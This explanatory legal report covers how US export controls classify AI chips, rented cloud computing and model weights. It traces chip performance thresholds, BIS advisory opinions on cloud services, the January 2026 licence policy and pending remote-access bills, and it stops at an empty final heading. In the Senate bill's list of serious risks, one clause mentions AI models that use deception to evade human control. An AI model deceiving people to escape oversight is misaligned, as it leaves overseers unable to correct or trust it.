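# How the law classifies AI chips, rented computing power and released model weights

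## What is being classified, and what does the legal label decide?

Export controls are rules that require government permission before certain goods, software or know-how can be sent abroad. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022, BIS has intermittently used the EAR to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for artificial intelligence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

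Controls of this kind suit goods that are physically shipped across a border, but AI capability often isn't transferred that way. A foreign laboratory can buy chips, rent chips that stay where they are, send questions to a model on somebody else's servers, or download a finished model. Lawyers classify these four routes differently, as goods, services, disputed "releases" of technology, and publications. Officials have begun to bring the treatment of two of these categories closer together. When it announced a new rule in November 2026, BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing the protections on remote access to advanced chips closer to the existing controls on shipping them. Whether the four routes are equivalent, and whether the law should treat them as equivalent, depends on details that tend to be lost in these categories.

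### The four routes

A laboratory that buys AI chips receives physical objects. The chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and a serious AI project links thousands of them in a data centre. The owner can run any program on them at any time until they wear out, and the seller cannot easily get them back.

A laboratory that rents chips has a contract and a login. The chips stay in the provider's data centre, possibly on another continent, and the laboratory uses them over a network (remote access), sending in code and data and receiving results. If the provider closes the account, the computing stops, but the laboratory keeps whatever it has already copied out, which may include an entire trained model.

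With a hosted model, the provider runs both the chips and the model. The user sends a prompt and receives only the answer. This is the easiest kind of access to cut off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

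A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called "open-weight", and nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them. One open-weight model is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

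Governments targeted chips first largely because chips, unlike files, are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that hardware is "excludable", meaning a government can keep a particular buyer from getting it. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to share, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. Rented computing power fits this distinction badly because the chip is a physical object but the customer uses it remotely.

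### Training a model and running it

Training a model and running it are different activities, and both use computing power. In training, a developer starts with a network whose weights are more or less random, feeds it a vast amount of text or other data, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights to make the next outputs slightly less wrong. The developer repeats this process an enormous number of times to produce the file of weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The chips use them to do arithmetic on a prompt and produce an answer.

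Sastry and colleagues describe training as the part of developing a model that uses the most computing power. Generating a single answer takes very little by comparison, although a company with many users may run many copies of the model at once.

It would be tidy if training made the capability and running merely used it. That was never quite true and it has become less so. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Some of that work refines a model for particular tasks. Some of it consists in letting the model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, which has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. So a laboratory that rents chips only to run an existing model may still get better performance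 by renting more of them. (More computing power in the initial training continues to help too.)

This matters to the law because officials often justify controls by citing training. One stated purpose of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train "advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", which official American texts have sometimes used in place of "AI" since autumn 2026. A laboratory can use chips, whether owned or rented, both to train models and to run them. With chips, someone who holds a model's weights can run the model and train it further. The user of a hosted model can ordinarily only have the host run it, but can save the answers and use them to train a different model, which is called distillation.

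### Four questions a lawyer has to answer

*Is there a controlled item?* BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits an "item" under the EAR to commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply that isn't software or technology. Software means programs fixed in some tangible medium. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, whether in a blueprint, a formula, a model or a conversation. The definition doesn't include services, which is one reason rented computing power has caused so much argument.

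BIS can regulate nearly everything located in the United States, American-made items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or derive from American technology, according to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Even a pencil in Ohio is "subject to the EAR", but BIS warns readers that this status doesn't by itself mean an item needs an export licence. Licence requirements come from other parts of the regulations, and many depend on whether the item appears on the Commerce Control List.

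Each entry on that list has an export control classification number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. An ECCN beginning 3A therefore covers electronic equipment. In January 2025, BIS gave certain model weights the number 4E091, which put them with technology for computers, and it removed the number in November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence. Information and software generally fall outside the EAR if they are "published", which the regulations define as made available to the public without restrictions on further sharing.

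Exporting an item means shipping or transmitting it out of the United States, so emailing a file from the United States to Shanghai counts. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport". A change of user or use within a single foreign country is an "in-country transfer", so the rules can apply to chips that change hands in Kuala Lumpur without leaving their warehouse.

Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in speech or writing. If this happens in the United States, the EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, called a "deemed export". For example, if an American chip company shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer who is in California on a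 work visa, it has legally exported technology to China, even though nothing has left the building. BIS applies the deemed-export rule to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that machines execute.

Under the definition, whether a release has occurred depends on what the foreign person learns. This is easy to decide in the example of the engineer, but harder when someone uses a computer remotely without seeing its design, or queries a model without seeing its weights.

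*Is the end use or the end user restricted?* An item that could otherwise be exported without a licence may need one because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. This is usually called an end-use control, or an end-user control when it depends on the recipient. BIS can base such a control on a company's nationality in a broad sense. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS pointed to a requirement, dating from November 2023, that depends on where a buyer has its headquarters or where its ultimate parent is located. The requirement still applies if the buyer has an office in a third country. The November 2026 rule also considers the customers a data centre will serve.

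Controls like these depend heavily on what the exporter knows, and BIS defines knowledge broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. Deliberately not asking where the chips are going therefore does not protect a seller.

*Is the act protected speech?* The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech, and courts have been especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech or require a licence for it in advance. An export licence is also permission in advance, which raises no difficulty for chips but may for information. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) reflect this problem in how they treat encryption software. A printed book that sets out an encryption program's source code is not itself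 subject to the regulations, but the same code in electronic form is, unless it meets separate conditions for public availability.

These questions depend on one another. If no item is subject to the EAR, there is usually no export or end use to regulate. But BIS also regulates some activities even when no such item is involved, such as support that Americans give to foreign missile or weapons programmes.

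### How a licence works

A licence is BIS's authorisation for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. The exporter first classifies the item, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use against the regulations. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission that applies under stated conditions without an application. If no exception fits, the exporter has to apply to BIS and wait for a decision.

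How BIS reviews a licence application depends on the policy for that kind of transaction. A rule on advanced chips in the Federal Register (2026), dated 15 January, uses two such policies. Officials have no default answer under "case-by-case" review, but under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends the exporter a letter giving the reason, and the refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the exporter offers a reply that BIS accepts. A licence requirement can therefore mean anything from some paperwork to an effective ban.

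Exporting without a required licence carries criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which can hurt more than the fine because other firms are then barred from taking part in export transactions with it. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports of chip-making machines to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) says the penalty reflected the maximum of twice the transaction value, which implies sales of around $126 million.

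The duty to ask about a transaction usually falls on whoever sends the item, and the legal label determines who that is. If the transaction is a sale of goods, the seller has to ask before shipping a known number of chips to a known buyer. If it is a service, nothing is shipped when the customer logs in, and any duty to ask may fall on whoever delivered the chips to the data centre, perhaps a year earlier and without having heard of the customer. If a model's answer counts as a release of technology, the developer has to know the user's nationality. If posting weights counts as publication, the developer may not have to ask anyone, and a government that wanted to impose a duty to ask might have to defend it in court.

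The label also affects the size of the penalty. The civil maximum is twice the price of the transaction or $374,474 per violation, whichever is greater. For an unlicensed sale of 1,000 chips for $30 million, the maximum is therefore $60 million. Twice the price of a free download of model weights is zero, so the maximum would be $374,474 per violation, if there was a violation at all.

### The running example

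Take an imaginary laboratory with its headquarters in China and no parent company elsewhere. Its staff work in China and it wants to build and use advanced AI. It does not appear by name on any American list of restricted parties, so whatever restrictions it meets come from the general rules. It receives these offers:

- (a) 1,000 advanced chips of American design, delivered to its own data centre in China.
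- (b) The rental of 1,000 such chips over a network, first in a data centre in Malaysia and then in one in the United States.
- (c) Prompts to a hosted model that an American company runs on servers in the United States.
- (d) A download of the weights of a model that an American company has trained.

China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and many of the rules on advanced chips refer to that group. Malaysia is not in it, but in November 2026 BIS named Malaysia as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that goods sent there may end up somewhere else. The chips in (a) and (b) are identical, so the two cases differ only in where the chips are and who holds them. The example does not specify whether the file in (d) is on a public web page or behind a private link, because the answer may depend on this.

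## How does US law classify an AI chip?

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by performance, so an engineer can usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip is on the Commerce Control List. The harder questions are whether American law applies to a chip made abroad, who ultimately owns the buyer, and how BIS decides on a licence application.

The entry for AI chips is ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips, so a seller can't avoid the rules by shipping a finished server. Some of these products already fell under another entry, for instance because they also encrypt data, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries. Chips and computers that meet the performance limits are called advanced computing items.

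### Scoring a chip

Most of the work an AI chip does consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. BIS uses it to calculate a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips tend to run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score much by quoting a different format. If the formats give different scores, the highest score counts.

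The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the TPP is almost identical. (Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS doesn't count those.) A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, and the H100 has more than three times that.

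BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a company could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sell them together. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 19.4. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of just 1,978 but the same density, so it would still need a licence for China. Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a company can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors.

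Less powerful chips fall under 3A090.b if they aren't already in 3A090.a and have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from the whole entry if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware.

### Designing chips to fit under the limits

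The limits have changed since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing products to fit under them. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its existing chips with slower connections, for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced performance density. BIS also wanted to simplify the calculation. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and BIS disagreed but rewrote the entry.

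Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch weights and other data from memory, is higher, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with about 3,350. Memory often limits a chip's performance when it runs a finished model, so the H20 is considerably more useful for that purpose than you would expect from its TPP.

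BIS can control a chip that falls below the limits by sending its maker an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. It used this power on the H20 in April 2025. A few months later, the Trump administration announced that it would allow H20 sales, and in December 2025 it announced that it would also permit sales of the much more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

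### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan. If TSMC ships a chip directly to China, it never enters the United States. US law can still apply to the chip through the foreign direct product rule, which makes some foreign-made items subject to the EAR because of the technology used to design or make them.

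The rule for advanced chips has two requirements. First, the chip must be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The second requirement concerns the chip's destination or the parties involved. A chip designed by a non-American company can meet both requirements, because chip designers rely heavily on American software and chip factories rely heavily on American equipment.

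In October 2023, BIS extended its 2022 controls on advanced chips, which had focused on China and Macau, to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups list countries because of concerns about national security or missile technology, or because of arms embargoes. The extension left out countries that also appear in certain groups of US partners. BIS would presume approval of license applications for most of the added countries, but it kept a presumption of denial for Macau and Group D:5.

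### Following the buyer's headquarters

The October 2023 controls also apply to buyers if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by having chips sent to an office in a country with looser rules. For example, its subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence even if an unrelated Malaysian company doesn't.

By 2026, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) traces the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which moved the headquarters requirement to a different part of the regulations. BIS stopped enforcing the rule that May, so companies reasonably asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the requirement the rule had moved. In guidance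 dated 31 May 2026, BIS said the headquarters requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

The answer raised a problem for data centres that had installed chips during the confusion. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" to keep using and servicing the chips "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator.

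### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China considerably easier to approve. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed certain applications case by case, where it previously presumed denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Scores worked out from the makers' specifications show which well-known chips are under the two limits:

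| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit. BIS named it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100 and H200.

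Being below the limits only earns an applicant a case-by-case review if it also meets a long list of conditions:

- The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The chips it sends to China and Macau can have no more than 50% of the combined TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States. For a single model, this amounts to counting chips.
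- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' performance.
- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
- It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers.
- It must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or any of six other named places, or whose company or ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
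- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

The last two conditions of the chip licence are unusual for a sale of goods because they control what happens later with rented computing power and trained models.

The 50% cap is less restrictive than it sounds because it counts American shipments from the time the chip first went on sale, so the allowance for a popular older chip is large. Khawam cites an estimate that the cap would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, around twice the number that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff on chips that take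 this route, though critics question whether the tariff is legal.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, argued that American interests are better served if Chinese AI runs on American chips. On this view, strict controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market and deprive American companies of revenue. Opponents doubt that the conditions would work. Khawam reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "significant verification challenges", since a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. This objection is weaker for conditions that BIS can check in the United States using sales figures and test results. BIS is much less able to see who is logging in to a data centre in Shenzhen, and the laboratory test shows only what a chip can do.

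### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets US defence policy, contains three chip measures. The House passed an earlier text by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, but Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

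The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in April, would give Congress a role in chip licences and divide chips into two groups. "Covered" chips include those with a TPP of at least 4,800, along with some weaker chips that have high density or bandwidth. BIS would have to send two congressional committees each proposed licence for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it. "Restricted" chips include those with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. BIS would have to refuse every licence for these. The H200, with a density of about 19.4, would be covered but not restricted, and the B200 would be restricted.

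The April bill also sets a much lower threshold for restricting many chips that came to market after 1 January 2026, to stop companies from designing another H20. A new chip with a TPP of 4,800 would be restricted, but the older and far more powerful H200 would not.

In the House's original version, Congress could use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The procedure comes from the law on arms exports. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales this way, none of which succeeded, largely because the president can veto the resolution. The notice might still matter because an administration would have to defend each sale in public.

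Unlike the negotiated defence bill, the April bill sets no end date for its ban on restricted chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, reads the defence bill's December text as banning exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. He also reads it as requiring the Commerce Department to introduce licensing for remote access to AI chips.

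The other two measures deal with ways around a ban on chip sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. American licences would matter much less if China could make enough advanced chips itself. McGuire says negotiators softened the bill, but that it would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can currently buy.

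### Can the laboratory buy 1,000 chips?

The Chinese laboratory's supplier in the example needs a BIS licence, and its chances of getting one depend mainly on the chip. An application for 1,000 B200s would face a presumption of denial. An application for 1,000 H200s could get a case-by-case review, and the order is so small that the volume cap would hardly matter. The supplier would still have to satisfy BIS about military use, security and remote users. The laboratory might also need its own government's approval. Khawam reports that Beijing has let large technology companies import H200s on conditions that reportedly include buying Chinese chips as well.

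The laboratory would be less likely to get a licence if it had the same H200s delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only for users in China and Macau, so BIS would apply a presumption of denial. For the B200s, if the defence bill becomes law and McGuire's reading is right, the bill would turn that presumption into an 18-month ban.

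## Is renting computing power an export?

Since 2009, BIS has generally said that renting out computing power is not an export. When a customer in China logs in to a data centre in Virginia, the chips stay in Virginia, so nobody has sent an item abroad. The customer doesn't learn how to design or make the chips, so no chip technology is released either. The provider is selling temporary use of a machine, which is a service and therefore not an "item" under the EAR.

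BIS set out this position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering particular questions from companies. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that each opinion depends on its own facts, that the opinions deal more with cloud providers than with cloud users, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Even so, the cloud industry has relied on them for most of its existence.

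### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether "grid" and "cloud" computing services were subject to the EAR if the provider sent the customer no controlled software or technology. Customers of these services store data or run programs on many linked machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the services weren't subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

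The company also asked whether a provider exports the results when a customer downloads them. BIS defines an exporter as someone in the United States who, as a "principal party in interest", can decide whether an item goes abroad. A principal party in interest is whoever gets the main benefit of the transaction. When a foreign customer downloads its own results, the customer gets that benefit, so BIS concluded that the provider isn't the exporter unless it is acting as the customer's agent. BIS added that the customer can't be the exporter either, because it isn't in the United States. By this reasoning, if the Chinese laboratory trained a model in Virginia and downloaded the weights, there would be no obvious exporter.

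Another question concerned computers exported under a licence exception called APP, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or over a network. BIS said the bar still applied if the computer became part of a cloud service, but not if customers used many machines at once and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. So BIS was already attaching conditions about remote users to hardware shipments in 2009.

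The request described customers running "pre-determined programs", and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. A laboratory that reserves 1,000 chips for months and uploads its own training code doesn't closely resemble those customers. The 2009 letter alone would therefore give a provider less protection than the industry's confidence in it suggests. However, BIS's next two opinions extended the letter's reasoning to new situations.

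### The 2011 and 2014 opinions

The 2011 opinion considered whether a cloud provider needed a licence for foreign network administrators working in the United States who might see controlled technology that customers stored on its servers. Letting them see it would normally count as a deemed export. BIS concluded that the provider didn't need a licence because it wasn't the exporter of its customers' data, and so couldn't be making a deemed export of it.

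The lawyer Clif Burns objected to this logic in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). He argued that anyone who lets a foreign national see controlled technology makes a deemed export, even if they aren't an ordinary exporter, which is why the rule has the word "deemed" in it. Burns has a good point, since the rule is about who receives the technology and applies even if nothing leaves the country. One could defend BIS by saying that the customer released the technology by putting the data on the server, but then the customer might be liable for the provider's choice of staff. Burns said the opinion didn't address that problem.

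A company asked BIS about software that customers use on a server without downloading it, now usually called software as a service. It also asked whether certain foreign government users would need a licence if the software contained restricted encryption. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported and there is no basis for a licence requirement. BIS noted that there might still be an export of technology.

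The 2009 opinion concerned renting a machine. The 2014 opinion matters well beyond ordinary business software because the software in that case was itself on the control list, and BIS still found that using its functions remotely was different from receiving it. DeButts (2014) wrote that the 2014 opinion completed the guidance on how such companies can lawfully serve customers abroad.

### What the opinions leave controlled

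A cloud provider can still export something by accident. Sending a customer a program that is subject to the EAR, perhaps one needed to connect to the service, is an export. So is providing manuals, instructions or consulting that aren't publicly available and teach the customer how to use the system. Whether these exports need a licence depends on the item and the destination, so the provider has to check.

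Customers also remain responsible for how they handle their own controlled data. In 2016 BIS made compliance easier by deciding that storing unclassified technology on a foreign server isn't an export if the customer encrypts it end to end to a specified standard and doesn't intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. According to Latham & Watkins, the export happens only when the customer gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the data, such as a decryption key.

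Some rules apply to services directly. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, Americans need a licence to provide services that they know will directly assist certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2009 that these services include cloud computing.

The Treasury's sanctions also apply to services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American company that lets a user in Iran run a program remotely. In BIS's view the company isn't exporting software, but it is exporting a service in violation of Treasury rules. The distinction between a service and an export is therefore specific to the EAR. The distinction matters for the Chinese laboratory because the Treasury has no comparable general embargo on China.

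### The May 2025 warning

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement that it described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS (2025) had determined that using advanced chips to train AI models could help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programmes in China and other D:5 countries, or in Macau. It warned that three kinds of activity might need a licence:

- Sending advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign data centre, that will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in one of these places.
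- Changing the use or user of chips that a foreign data centre already has, so that they train models for such a company.
- Providing support or services, as an American person or company, that may assist such training.

All of these depend on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. In the 2025 statement, BIS reminded companies that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

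A company needs a licence under the three descriptions only if it knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition is in the sentence introducing the descriptions, which themselves mention only training for companies based in the listed places and so could include a Shenzhen start-up building a translation app. BIS didn't require a licence for all Chinese training runs, but it did tell suppliers that such runs are a reason to look for warning signs.

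Suppose the Chinese laboratory rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia to train a general-purpose model, and nothing connects it to the military. The statement would not clearly require a licence. If the provider's sales team learned that a military-intelligence agency was paying for the project, an American provider would need a licence, and a foreign provider might need one to let the laboratory use its chips. If the data centre were in the United States, the third activity on the list would be the relevant one, because nothing would be shipped abroad or transferred within a foreign country.

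BIS wrote only about training and did not directly address customers who rent chips to run a finished model. BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies hadn't violated the EAR.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress thought a warning about weapons was too narrow. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, argued for going further in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

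The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network connection from a different location. The item must be subject to U.S. jurisdiction, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

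The bill wouldn't itself prohibit any rental. BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses needed a licence. It would also have to keep two congressional committees informed, but wouldn't need their approval.

Four senators had introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) differs from the House text on nearly every point that determines how many companies it might affect:

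| | House text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
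| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risks, including training AI models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, that automate cyberattacks, or that use deception to evade human control. The examples also include offensive cyber operations and surveillance designed to undermine human rights.

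The bill the House debated applied to any foreign person, although Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told members during the debate that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That description is true of the Senate bill. A German bank using ordinary American software could fall within the House definition if the Secretary made the necessary finding.

### Which cloud services should count?

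The Senate bill covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents basic computing resources and installs its own software. It does not cover two other common kinds of cloud service. With "platform as a service", the provider also manages the machines and supplies the tools for building and running programs. With "software as a service", the customer uses a finished application.

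*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, criticises this definition as too narrow. The Senate bill would cover the Chinese laboratory's rental of bare machines in Malaysia to train a model, but not its use of a managed training service running on the same chips with the same data. IAPS recommends adding platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

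The criticism is persuasive. Both arrangements use the same chips for the same training run, and a provider that manages the training is probably better placed to notice what the customer is doing. An exemption for managed services would also give Chinese customers a reason to switch to those services.

IAPS would keep the Senate's restriction to listed items, because a broader law might give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. It is more cautious about including software as a service, which could let BIS control access to hosted AI models. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models made that power more than theoretical. IAPS thinks the House text already appears to allow such control, and that Congress should set careful limits if it wants BIS to have this power.

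### The providers' objections

The cloud industry built its compliance systems on the old rule that supplying computing power isn't an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns of significant disruption because providers have worked on that assumption for nearly twenty years. Providers might have to verify customers, trace who ultimately owns them and document individual transactions. Latham & Watkins advises cloud users to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending.

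Supporters can reply that the bill gives BIS a power it needn't use on everyone. Baker McKenzie notes that the serious-risk requirement suggests some cloud services would be unaffected. The requirement offers only modest protection under the House text, because the Secretary decides what counts as a serious risk. The Senate bill offers more protection because it has a shorter list of customers and an expiry date. It would also require a public report within a year, with recommendations for minimising compliance costs.

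There is also a practical objection. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it couldn't see what programs its customers were running. Cloud customers pay partly for privacy, so a provider may not know whether rented chips are training a model or simulating the weather. But it does know who pays the bill and how many chips they use. A rule based on where the customer is headquartered would therefore be much less intrusive than one based on the purpose of each program.

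American technology companies also worry about losing foreign customers' trust. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google opposed a separate chip-tracking bill. The group argued that even the impression of deepening government control over American technology was harmful. The same concern applies to the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which could cover customers in friendly countries. It is weaker against the Senate bill, which names four countries.

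Supporters think the amount of computing involved justifies the drawbacks. IAPS cites reports that Chinese users may be remotely accessing the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that closing the gap also requires making cloud providers verify their customers' identities. Neither bill requires this, so BIS would have to do so by regulation.

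The Cloud Security Act, a lighter proposal from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would place little burden on providers, but those that chose not to look for misuse would have nothing to report.

### Where the bill stands

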